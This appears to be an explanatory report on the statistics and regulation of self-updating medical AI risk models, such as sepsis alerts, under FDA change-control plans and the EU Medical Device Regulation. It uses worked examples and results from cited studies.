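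Evidence on the size of these effects comes mostly from simulation. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes simulations by Akhil Vaid and colleagues of hospitals acting on their models' predictions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. Deploying one model can therefore make a hospital's data less reliable for training another, and an update procedure that tracks only the alerts of the model being updated would miss the cause. The simulations involved full retraining, not just recalibration, and they don't show how often these feedback loops arise in real hospitals.

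Liley's team doesn't object to simple updating when nobody acts on the score, for instance when a heart surgery model is used only to tell patients their prognosis. For scores that guide treatment, they called the FDA's 2019 proposal to allow updates "potentially seriously flawed".

### Recovering the risk without treatment

The most dependable solution is to withhold the score from a random group of patients and recalibrate on them. In the septic shock example, withholding it from 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients would give an estimate of 40%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points, but would also lead to 30 more cases of shock every month. The better the treatment works, the more additional cases withholding the score would cause. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, add that the ethical objection to withholding the score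 grows once the tool is part of standard care.

Hospitals can run such experiments when the stakes are lower. *Clinical deployment environments* (Harris, Bonnici and colleagues, 2022) reports that a small team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, completed ten randomised trials in one year, using tools that included randomised alerts.

An easier approach is to look only at patients who received no extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can validly detect a change in calibration under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. The other is that any bias from such unrecorded factors stays constant over time. These conditions don't ensure that overall measures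 such as the AUROC are valid, because the untreated patients mostly have low scores. The data used for monitoring must also be separate from the data used for updating.

When the team applied the method to a calculator for nausea after surgery, the method raised an alarm for the locked version during the covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. But the method needs some untreated patients at every level of risk, and the septic shock example has none above the threshold because staff treat everyone the model flags. In the study's simulations, excessive trust in a model could likewise delay the detection of a decline in its performance.

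Ansari's team instead corrects the observed figures for the effect of the treatment. If A is an alert, D is the outcome and CE is the change in the overall outcome rate that the model has caused, the positive predictive value without the model's influence is:

P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the septic shock example, 10% of flagged patients go into shock and alerts fire for 10% of all patients. The model has lowered the overall rate of shock from 8.5% to 5.5%, so CE is −3 percentage points. Dividing that 3-point reduction by the 10% alert rate gives 30%, so the corrected predictive value is 10% + 30% = 40%, which is correct. In the study's simulations, where the model's real performance never changed, raising the probability of intervention by 0.16 distorted the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the predictive value by about 65%, but the corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

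The method's weak point is its estimate of CE. If the hospital thought that treatment had prevented 100 cases a month instead of 300, the corrected value would be 20%, and the alert would be close to switching off. Estimating CE from routine records requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, and assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. I would not let software recalibrate a model that guides treatment based on such an estimate alone, but the method is a valuable check on a model that seems to be failing.

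### Slow decline through acceptable updates

An update can also be slightly worse than the version it replaces and still pass a reasonable test. Drug researchers call the accumulation of such small losses bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before, several generations of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the original.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the same could happen to medical software under various automatic approval policies. A proposed update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them improved. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Every update was acceptable under this definition, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower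 than at the start.

Their most cautious policy compares a proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. The significance levels of its tests must add up to no more than 0.2 over any 15 time points, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in that period to 0.2. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Ranking of models keeps changing |
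|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.773 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | Not reported |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | Not reported |
| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.633 |

The policy that compared updates only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. The one that compared them only with the first version achieved about half the improvement of the other two updating policies in the second simulation. The budgeted policy avoided both problems but improved the software more slowly. When a developer kept retraining a model on growing data, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under the budgeted policy and 0.922 when every update was approved, although both finished at about 0.95.

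The last column shows the troubling case, in which each proposal was worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. The budgeted policy finished 14 points below a model that was never updated. The policy's guarantee assumes a constant population, but models are usually updated because the population has changed. The study suggests that experts might do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

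Repeated testing creates a related problem even if the proposed updates don't get worse over time. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that if each bad update has a probability η of passing its check, the probability that at least one of G bad updates passes is 1 − (1 − η)^G. With η = 5% and one bad update a month, this probability is 46% after one year and 95% after five.

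The solution is to make the check stricter with each update. Update number r gets a share of the total error budget proportional to 1/r², so the first gets about 61% and the tenth only 0.6%, and the shares together never exceed the total. In two examples with AI agents that carry out statistical tests, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation and stayed below the 5% target with it. However, the validator in this setting can simulate as many new datasets as needed, with the right answer known in advance, whereas a hospital has to wait for new patients to get new data.

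When data are scarce, developers may be tempted to test every update on the same patients. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that a developer then gradually learns the peculiarities of the test set from the decisions to approve or reject updates, and it proposes stricter tests to compensate. Changing the test set can also mislead. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), the FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues give an example in which performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 only because the new test patients are easier. They recommend running the old and new versions on the same current data and also checking the new version on older data.

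These problems matter much more for retraining than for correcting an intercept and slope. Recalibration can't change the order of patients, so it can't gradually lower the AUROC. If the software fits each correction to the original model's scores, an error in one correction doesn't carry over into the next. But the balance between missed cases and false alarms at a fixed threshold can still shift gradually.

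### Online recalibration with a guarantee

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, offer a method designed for continuous use. Two of the four authors worked at the FDA, which also funded the research. Their method, Bayesian logistic regression (BLR), uses the ordinary recalibration formula but treats the intercept and slope as uncertain:

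1. Estimate the intercept and slope on an initial set of patients, and centre a bell-shaped range of plausible values on them.
2. When a new patient arrives, predict the risk by averaging over all the plausible values.
3. When the outcome is known, give more weight to the values that predicted it well.
4. Repeat for the next patient.

A narrow starting range keeps the predictions close to the original model until there is strong evidence against it. This protects against noise in the same way as applying only part of a correction. A variant called MarBLR assumes that the correct intercept and slope can change, with a set probability at each step. It follows drift more quickly but is more sensitive to noise.

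The guarantee concerns log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. "Type I regret" is the amount by which the updating method's average loss exceeds that of the locked original. For BLR with d adjustable numbers and T patients, it is at most of the order of:

(d/T) · ln(1 + T/d)

Leaving out constants, the bound for an intercept and slope is about 0.08 after 100 patients and 0.002 after 10,000. A user can narrow the starting range until the bound is small enough, and for recalibration the researchers limited it to 5% of the original model's initial loss. The study also bounds "Type II regret", which measures the opposite failure of updating too slowly compared with the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight.

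These bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an adversary, so they don't require a stable population or a good original model. This is an advantage over approval policies that fail when the population changes. The bounds do require correct outcomes, and in the basic procedure each patient's outcome is known before the next prediction.

The simulations followed 500 patients at a time, with 50 repetitions, while the link between patients' characteristics and the outcome shifted. On a calibration index where 0 is perfect, the locked model averaged 0.910 in the detailed results (0.828 in the abstract), BLR averaged 0.265 and MarBLR averaged 0.241.

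They then used records of 108,002 admissions to UCSF Health in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020 to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Of these admissions, 2,756 had the diagnosis. They fitted the original model to the first 2,500 admissions.

| Method | Calibration index (0 is best) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 1.526 | 0.904 |
| BLR recalibration | 0.693 | 0.906 |
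| MarBLR recalibration | 0.450 | 0.907 |
| BLR combining the original with a regularly refitted model | 0.429 | 0.924 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.657 | 0.924 |

This is strong evidence that continuous recalibration can work on real, drifting hospital data. The test was retrospective, though, so no doctor acted on the updated predictions. Much of the correction consisted of gradually lowering the scores as COPD diagnoses became less common. The algorithm could not determine whether fewer patients had the disease or doctors were recording it less often.

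### What an average leaves out

BLR's guarantee covers average performance over the whole period, so a model can still perform badly for short periods. To test this, Feng and colleagues combined the original model with one that was refitted on the latest 75 patients, then abruptly on only the latest 30. All the updating methods got worse when the refitted model deteriorated, then recovered as they gave it less weight. BLR's average AUROC was still 0.658, compared with 0.624 for the locked model, but the recovery did not help patients seen while performance was poor. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting the length and severity of periods of poor calibration.

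One possible safeguard is to let the software withhold its prediction. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposes a method that assigns a fixed loss to each abstention and keeps the average loss below that value plus a small margin. In simulations, the method learned to abstain more when performance dropped often. The bound assumes that the population changes only by a limited amount at each step and that every outcome in the monitoring data is correct. The method also assumes that the loss from abstaining is known and constant, which is questionable for a sepsis alert on a night shift.

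Recalibrating to the average can also make predictions worse for a small group of patients. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, but the true risk has fallen to 8% for nine tenths of patients and risen to 12% for the rest. The overall rate is 8.4%, so recalibration moves every prediction to 8.4%. This reduces the error for the majority from 2 percentage points to 0.4, but increases it for the minority from 2 points to 3.6.

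In the BLR simulations, one group made up 20% of patients and the other 80%. Recalibrating everyone together with MarBLR improved the index from 1.371 to 0.590 in the smaller group and from 0.612 to 0.176 in the larger one. The smaller group was about twice as badly calibrated as the larger one before recalibration and more than three times as badly calibrated afterward. Allowing a separate correction for each group resulted in an index of 0.498 in the smaller group and 0.233 in the larger one.

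To guarantee the result for a subgroup, a hospital needs to run a separate copy of the algorithm for that subgroup, and data are again scarce. If a group accounts for 5% of the imaginary hospital's 200 sepsis cases a month, it has 10 cases a month, and the 95% interval for its observed-to-expected ratio runs from 46% below the estimate to 86% above. The hospital also has to know in advance which groups to watch.

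### When the guarantee holds and patients do worse

BLR's bound doesn't guarantee protection against feedback loops. It holds even when the model's own predictions influence the outcomes, but it compares the updated and original models on the outcomes that occurred while the updated model was in use. It doesn't measure how patients would have fared if the original had stayed in use.

In the septic shock example, suppose the software weights all outcomes since launch equally, much as BLR does once it has plenty of data. Its prediction for the high-risk group stays around 20%, and 20% of those patients go into shock. Its average log loss in that group is 0.50, whereas the original model would have predicted 40% for the same patients and had a loss of 0.59. By this measure, updating improved the model and the guarantee holds, yet the number of patients going into shock has doubled from 100 a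 month to 200.

Wrong outcome labels defeat the guarantee in the same way. If an interface loses half of the sepsis diagnoses, the recalibrated model will fit the remaining recorded diagnoses better than the original does, and its log loss will be lower. More data and a tighter bound would only strengthen the statistical support for the wrong correction. Fixing the error requires information from outside the update data, such as outcomes from patients whose doctors never saw the score, a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's effect, or a call from the laboratory about a data problem.

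## What does United States device law allow?

United States law lets a medical AI model update itself if the FDA has authorised the updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Few AI devices have one, and there is no well-known example of a plan that lets software release its own changes.

### When a change needs a new submission

Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised carry moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their manufacturers usually file a 510(k) notification, which has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use a procedure called De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. (Congress has excluded some decision-support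 software from the definition of a device, so these rules don't cover it.)

The test for a change depends on the device's route to market. For a 510(k) device, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new notification for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in intended use. For a device with premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39(a) requires a supplement for a change affecting safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies. The premarket approval test is stricter because the effect doesn't have to be significant.

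Manufacturers apply these tests themselves. If a company decides that a change needs no submission, it documents the change internally, and for a high-risk device it also tells the FDA in a periodic report. The FDA can disagree later. The consultancy Innolitics describes a warning letter in which the agency publicly rejected such a decision by the device maker Nihon Kohden.

### Does moving a threshold count?

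Neither test mentions decision thresholds, so the answer depends on how changing the threshold affects patients. At the imaginary sepsis hospital, raising the corrected threshold from 7.7% to 10.9% would spare staff 133 false alerts a month but miss 14 more septic patients, which could clearly affect safety. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on PCCPs supports this reading. Such plans cover only changes that would generally need a submission, and the FDA's first example is a plan to reduce an alarm's false-positive rate while allowing a small loss of sensitivity.

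Small daily changes are harder to classify. When sepsis became rarer, the right correction lowered every patient's log-odds by 0.95. Spread over 30 days, that is about 0.03 a day, which would lower a patient's predicted risk from 20% to only 19.5% on the first day. A manufacturer that judged each day's change separately might never file anything, even though the same patient's predicted risk would be 8.8% after a month.

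It makes more sense to treat the updating rule as the change. Once a manufacturer installs the rule, the device can change in any way the rule permits, which could significantly affect safety. By contrast, users do not change the device when they adjust a setting within the range the FDA has already cleared for them.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper proposed that manufacturers could include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in a device's original submission. In December 2022, Congress put the idea into law by adding section 515C to the device statute. A change consistent with an authorised plan now needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement. The section applies to all devices, not just those that use AI. It also lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes and require notice if the device doesn't function as intended under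 the plan.

The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (the date given by the National Law Review). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the reissued text in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A longer extract of their alert, published on Mondaq under the same title, shows that manufacturers must still specify whether changes are automatic or manual, whether they apply everywhere or locally, and how often they may occur. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and only the statute and the regulations bind manufacturers.

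### What a plan contains

The FDA's summary of the August 2025 guidance lists the same three parts that the December 2024 text sets out in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.
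- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together, against the device without any changes.

A predetermined change control plan is optional, as the FDA stressed to manufacturers in a January 2025 webinar. A company without one can keep filing a new submission for each significant change. Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

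Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that departing from an authorised plan without permission may make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which exposes it to seizure or an injunction. Not making a planned change doesn't count as a departure, so self-updating software can keep its current version whenever an update is in doubt.

Section 515C also limits how far slow decline could spread between products. A competitor seeking a 510(k) by comparison with a device that has a plan must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

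### The intensive-care alarm

The FDA illustrates the system with a hypothetical intensive care alarm that uses an AI model to detect when a patient is becoming unstable, based on signals such as blood pressure, oxygen level and heart rhythm. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires the reduction to be statistically significant and sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

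In the first scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change and releases it without a new submission. In the second, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the company needs a new submission.

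Because the plan measures the margin from the original device, it guards against the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues simulated.

The FDA leaves the numbers in this example blank. If the original alarm catches 90% of episodes, the number of episodes needed to test a 5-point margin is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 280

With that many episodes, a retrained model that is exactly as sensitive as the original has an 80% chance of passing. An intensive care unit with two episodes a day would need nearly five months to collect them, while a manufacturer pooling data from 50 such units would need three days. Frequent updates are therefore much more realistic for a model that a manufacturer updates across a large network than for one that adapts to a single ward.

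### What the FDA says about automatic updates

The guidance expressly covers changes that software implements automatically. In the December 2024 text, the FDA says it "will consider" plans for such changes, while recognising that they bring "an additional degree of complexity". Its decision will depend on the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes, and its experience reviewing such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates, and recommends discussing them with the agency before filing.

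The FDA also accepts that updates could happen anywhere from once a year or less to continuously during use. Changes may differ between hospitals or even patients, provided the plan explains which local conditions justify them.

So US law does not ban automatic recalibration. But the FDA's phrase "will consider" commits the agency only to reviewing a plan, and manufacturers have little precedent to follow. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance releases its own updates.

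### A sepsis threshold that changes every night

To see how hard the expectations are to meet, suppose a manufacturer proposes a plan for the sepsis alert. Every night, the software will adjust the alert threshold, but not the risk scores, to keep about 30% of alerts correct. The threshold starts at 7.7% and must stay between 5% and 12%.

The change is easy to specify because a fixed formula adjusts one number within fixed limits. The manufacturer can test the device at both limits before filing, which is impossible for a neural network that may retrain itself in countless ways. But the limits protect patients only if they apply to the right scale. The table again assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that only the prevalence of sepsis changes.

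| Threshold limited to 5–12% on | Sensitivity when 5% have sepsis | Sensitivity when 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Original risk scores | 86% to 73% | 86% to 73% |
| Recalibrated risk scores | 86% to 73% | 73% to 57% |

If the software also recalibrated the scores, the alert could miss 43% of septic patients and still meet the same limits. A manufacturer that wants to guarantee a minimum sensitivity should therefore set the limits on the original scores or on sensitivity itself.

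Limits also block some updates that the rule requires. After prevalence falls to 2%, the threshold would have to rise to 24% on the original scale for 30% of alerts to be correct. The software would stop raising it at 12%, where about 19% of alerts are correct. It should then notify someone, because the situation is outside what the FDA authorised.

#### Separate test data

The FDA recommends testing an update on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Testing a higher threshold takes fewer patients than testing a retrained model, because raising the threshold can remove true alerts but not add any. The software only needs to count the septic patients whose scores fall between the old threshold and the new one.

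Even so, one night provides far too few patients to test an update. If none of the septic patients in the test falls between the old and new thresholds, the test still needs 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that the update loses less than 5 points of sensitivity, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At 200 septic cases a month, collecting that many takes nine days, or 18 if the software reserves half the patients for choosing the threshold. A nightly update would have to reuse most of the previous night's test patients, and one of the FDA's sample questions is how a manufacturer will prevent bias from reusing test data.

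The agency also says test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the development data. This is poorly suited to a threshold set for one hospital, because testing it on patients elsewhere can't show whether it suits that hospital. The guidance does allow site-specific changes. In another of its examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for patients with a particular disorder and releases the update only at the sites where it applies.

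#### Acceptance criteria

Software can easily apply a numerical criterion, and the FDA expects a manufacturer to record a failed update and not release it. Baumhardt points out that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a change. If an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test again. Investigating a cause takes judgement, so a fully automatic system should treat every failure as final.

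Choosing the criterion is harder. When sepsis became rarer, correcting the risk scores and keeping the alert at 7.7% reduced sensitivity from 80% to 65%. A rule like the intensive-care alarm's, with a 5-point margin, would reject that correction. Yet if one true alert is worth twelve false ones, the hospital comes out ahead:

- Without the correction, 160 true and 980 false alerts are worth 160 − 980/12 ≈ 78 true alerts.
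- With the correction, 131 true and 412 false alerts are worth 131 − 412/12 ≈ 97 true alerts.

A plan could use this weighted total as its criterion, but the FDA would have to accept in advance that missing 29 more septic patients a month can be an improvement. A fixed sensitivity margin is easier to defend but would block some good recalibrations.

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. This is simple when each version is a single threshold, because the software can apply all three to the same recent patients.

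#### Changes in what the data mean

In the ventilator example's second scenario, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer in the test data) from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. By the same logic, the 2016 change in the definition of sepsis would have stopped a plan based on the old definition. This is a valuable safeguard if someone notices the change, but if a hospital starts coding sepsis differently without announcing it, the software will keep following the plan.

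The FDA's sample questions cover biased data, changes in clinical practice and errors in the reference standard, but not feedback loops, in which treatment prompted by the device alters the outcomes that the manufacturer will use to update it. For a sepsis alert, that omission matters more than most of the details the agency does request, because every statistical test in the plan could miss a harmful feedback loop. A careful manufacturer would address the problem anyway, perhaps under the heading of bias.

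#### Labelling, notice and rollback

The labelling should describe the version in use, including any site-specific changes. Printed instructions would soon be out of date if the threshold changed every night, so the manufacturer would need an electronic label that changes with the software. The label has to match the software exactly, because describing a change before the software has made it could count as misbranding. Many devices also need a new identification code for each new version. If every threshold were a new version, each hospital could need 365 codes a year. The manufacturer should therefore use the plan to agree with the FDA whether the "version" is the current threshold or the rule that produces it.

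Users also need to know about changes. They would soon stop reading a nightly message, so displaying the current threshold beside each alert would probably work better. The FDA's sample questions include whether users can read the new labelling before an update and whether they can opt out of the update. Offering that choice every night would put a human decision back into the process.

Rollback is technically simple, since the software only has to restore an earlier number. Deciding when to do it takes longer, because staff may notice a surge in false alerts within hours but can detect a rise in missed cases only as diagnoses are confirmed.

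The plan falls short more because it updates too often than because it is automatic. Weekly calculation with a longer window of test patients would still reuse data, while a monthly update could use 200 new cases each time. A computer could release that monthly update unattended and still meet nearly every expectation on the list.

### Can a manufacturer approve a rule once?

A separate set of regulations governs how manufacturers control their designs. Until 2 February 2026, the Quality System regulation required them to review and approve design changes and document each approval. A revised regulation then replaced most of that text with an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall, and ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to approve design changes before implementing them.

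A PCCP doesn't remove this duty. The FDA says manufacturers must carry out planned changes under their quality system, and it must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the company's manufacturing controls don't conform. But the FDA doesn't say whether a single approval of an updating rule covers every change the rule later produces.

The FDA's distinction between automatic and manual changes is the best argument that device law allows automatic recalibration. If the quality rules required a person to approve every new threshold, no update could be automatic, and the agency's offer to consider automatic updates would be meaningless. One can also see the nightly threshold as an output of the approved design, like the dose that dosing software calculates.

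But guidance can't waive a regulation, and the December 2024 guidance repeats the duty to review and approve design changes, with no exception for automatic ones. A manufacturer that uses a PCCP has already accepted that its updates are modifications that would otherwise need a submission, so it would be awkward to tell an inspector that they are ordinary output.

Approving the rule seems sufficient for the sepsis threshold, because a person can examine the formula, the limits and the tests, and foresee every value the software might set. The software would still have to record each change and its test results. The argument is much weaker for automatic retraining, because nobody can examine the resulting models in advance. Until the FDA addresses the point directly, a company would be wise to raise it in the agency's pre-submission programme, which lets manufacturers get feedback before they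 file.

### Devices that adapt to one patient

Some devices already change their behaviour without anyone approving each adjustment. Automated insulin pumps, which alter the dose as new glucose readings arrive, were on the US market years before Congress created PCCPs. The manufacturer tests the adjustment rule as part of the original device, so a dose change that follows the rule doesn't change the device.

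A manufacturer could try to describe the sepsis software in the same way. If the inputs are the patient's test results and the hospital's last 1,000 outcomes, the same inputs always give the same alert, and the software is technically a locked model. The manufacturer would submit the updating rule as part of the original product and would not need a PCCP for the changes the rule produces.

This argument has some force, but the FDA doesn't have to accept the label. Its guidance treats changes based on "a specific clinical site or individual patients" as local adaptations that a plan should describe. The evidence also differs, because a trial of an insulin pump can test the whole cycle of dose, response and next dose in the same patient, with glucose readings every few minutes. A sepsis updater uses data from past patients to change care for future ones, and its feedback loop may take months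 to appear. To justify the comparison, a manufacturer would need to test the updating rule in operation over a long period, not just the initial model.

### Few manufacturers have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined how often manufacturers use PCCPs. Eglovitch (2026) reports the results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

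Use of PCCPs may be growing. Innolitics counted 12 PCCPs and 86 AI device authorisations in the second quarter of 2026. If every plan belonged to one of those devices, about 14% of the devices had one. The two counts may use different methods, so this figure is rough.

Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek's team found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, a notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used revised labelling or instructions, 33% messages in the software's interface, and 30% direct correspondence. These methods suit occasional releases better than a threshold that changes every night.

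Eglovitch doesn't say how many plans, if any, permit automatic release. In December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. There could be an unpublicised exception, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from public summaries. Still, a company that wanted to release recalibrations automatically would probably be among the first to ask for permission.

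Dabek's team found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience could generally obtain a plan, so the low numbers don't prove that the FDA is blocking such requests. The team concluded that there were "unidentified barriers" to wider use. One plausible barrier is that a plan requires a company to design and justify tests for updates it may never make, while with an ordinary submission it can wait until it knows what it wants to change.

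The rules for monitoring devices after release are also under discussion. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how well AI devices perform in actual use. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has since ordered the agency to identify any changes to its legal powers it would need to oversee that performance.

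## Why is self-updating medical AI hard to certify in the European Union?

European law does not forbid medical devices that update themselves, but most devices need a certificate from a notified body before they can be sold. Notified bodies have said they consider a device that learns in use certifiable only if the manufacturer keeps it within validated limits. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts changes planned in advance. That exemption does not yet apply to medical devices, and a pending reform could replace it before it does.

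The main EU law on medical devices is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021. A parallel regulation with very similar rules on changes covers laboratory tests. Two MDR provisions make self-updating software hard to certify. Annex I, section 17.1, requires repeatability, and Annex IX, section 4.10, requires manufacturers to submit changes that could affect safety or performance to the notified body.

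### Does repeatability mean identical outputs?

Under section 17.1, manufacturers must design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an article by two Hogan Lovells lawyers, considers whether repeatability means identical outputs under identical conditions. If so, no learning device could comply. At the imaginary sepsis hospital, the intercept correction lowered one patient's predicted risk from 20% to 8.8%, although nothing in the patient's record had changed.

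But reading section 17.1 that way would also forbid any new software version that changes a prediction, even one that a notified body had approved. That reading can't be right, because the MDR has a procedure for approving changes that affect performance. Measurement scientists also use "repeatability" more narrowly, to mean agreement between measurements by the same instrument in the same conditions over a short time. A laboratory analyser is still repeatable after a technician recalibrates it.

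The words "in line with their intended use" also help. Software whose stated purpose is to estimate a patient's current risk at that hospital performs badly if it still shows 20% after the real risk has fallen to 8.8%.

A more workable test of repeatability is whether the same patient data and recalibration settings always give the same result. A logistic model with a changing intercept passes if the software records every intercept and the dates it was used, so that an investigator can reproduce past alerts. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs anyway. However, the MDR doesn't define repeatability, and a cautious notified body could take a stricter view. Hogan Lovells describes traditional assessments as "all about reproducibility of the same result under the same conditions".

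### Which changes need approval?

Section 4.10 is the more serious obstacle. A manufacturer must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the safety or performance of the approved device, or the conditions for its use. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a complete new assessment or only a review of the change, which ends in a supplement to the certificate. The effect doesn't have to be significant, so the requirement is stricter than the American one for 510(k) devices and closer to the one for devices with premarket approval. A manufacturer would clearly have to report an intercept correction that cuts an alert's sensitivity from 80% to 65%.

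Reviewing a change to an approved device takes time. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down certain uniform quality management and procedural requirements* (April 2026) would give a notified body 30 days to review a proposed change, 90 more if further assessment proved necessary, and 20 to issue the supplement. The notified body could pause this 140-day review period up to five times while it waited for answers from the manufacturer. The Commission intends these limits to improve on current practice, where it found that timelines varied widely and often had no clear rationale. Even so, a manufacturer that recalibrated monthly would have four more corrections due before a 140-day review of the first one ended.

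Formally, section 4.10 covers only devices that have their own certificate for their technical documentation. These are mainly class III devices, which carry the highest risk, and some implants. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines the documentation of representative devices. The manufacturer must report substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices. Software belongs in class III if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm, and in class IIb if the worst likely result is a serious deterioration in health or surgery, so a sepsis alert could arguably belong in either class.

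The manufacturer of a class IIb alert could argue that a small nightly correction does not substantially change anything the company has to report. This is reasonable, but the argument helps only a company that already has its certificate. To get one, a company has to show the notified body its procedure for changing the model.

As in the United States, frequent updates could also mean frequent new device identifiers. Annex VI of the MDR requires a new identifier when a software modification changes the original performance or the interpretation of data. To avoid this, a manufacturer would need to persuade the notified body that "original performance" means the range the manufacturer validated, not the performance on the day of release.

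### What notified bodies say they will certify

In November 2024, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, and IG-NB, its German counterpart, published *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, a joint questionnaire that shows manufacturers what assessors will want to know. It explains that learning generally changes a device's performance, and that a change beyond some threshold may count as significant and require a new assessment before the changed device goes on the market.

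The two associations report that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove that a device conforms to the law if it updates its underlying model through self-learning in the field. They also report that notified bodies do not currently consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to ensure the device operates safely within the scope of the validation in its technical documentation.

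The associations' concern about changes in performance probably applies to recalibration too, even though recalibration adjusts only the model's output and leaves the underlying model alone. Correcting an intercept can change an alert's performance more than retraining does.

The exception is more promising because a manufacturer can validate a recalibration rule over its whole range. Suppose the sepsis software is allowed to correct its intercept automatically up to a fixed limit, while the alert threshold stays at a predicted risk of 7.7%. The table assumes, as before, that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that only the prevalence of sepsis changes.

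| Largest correction allowed, in log-odds | Prevalence the software can follow | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 either way | 3.9% to 6.3% | 77% to 83% | 88% to 92% |
| 0.5 either way | 3.1% to 8.0% | 73% to 86% | 85% to 94% |
| 1 either way | 1.9% to 12.5% | 64% to 91% | 79% to 96% |

The narrowest limit keeps the software close to its original performance but prevents it from adjusting to the fall in prevalence from 5% to 2%, which needed a shift of 0.95. The widest limit allows that adjustment, but the notified body would then have to certify an alert that might miss anywhere from 9% to 36% of septic patients.

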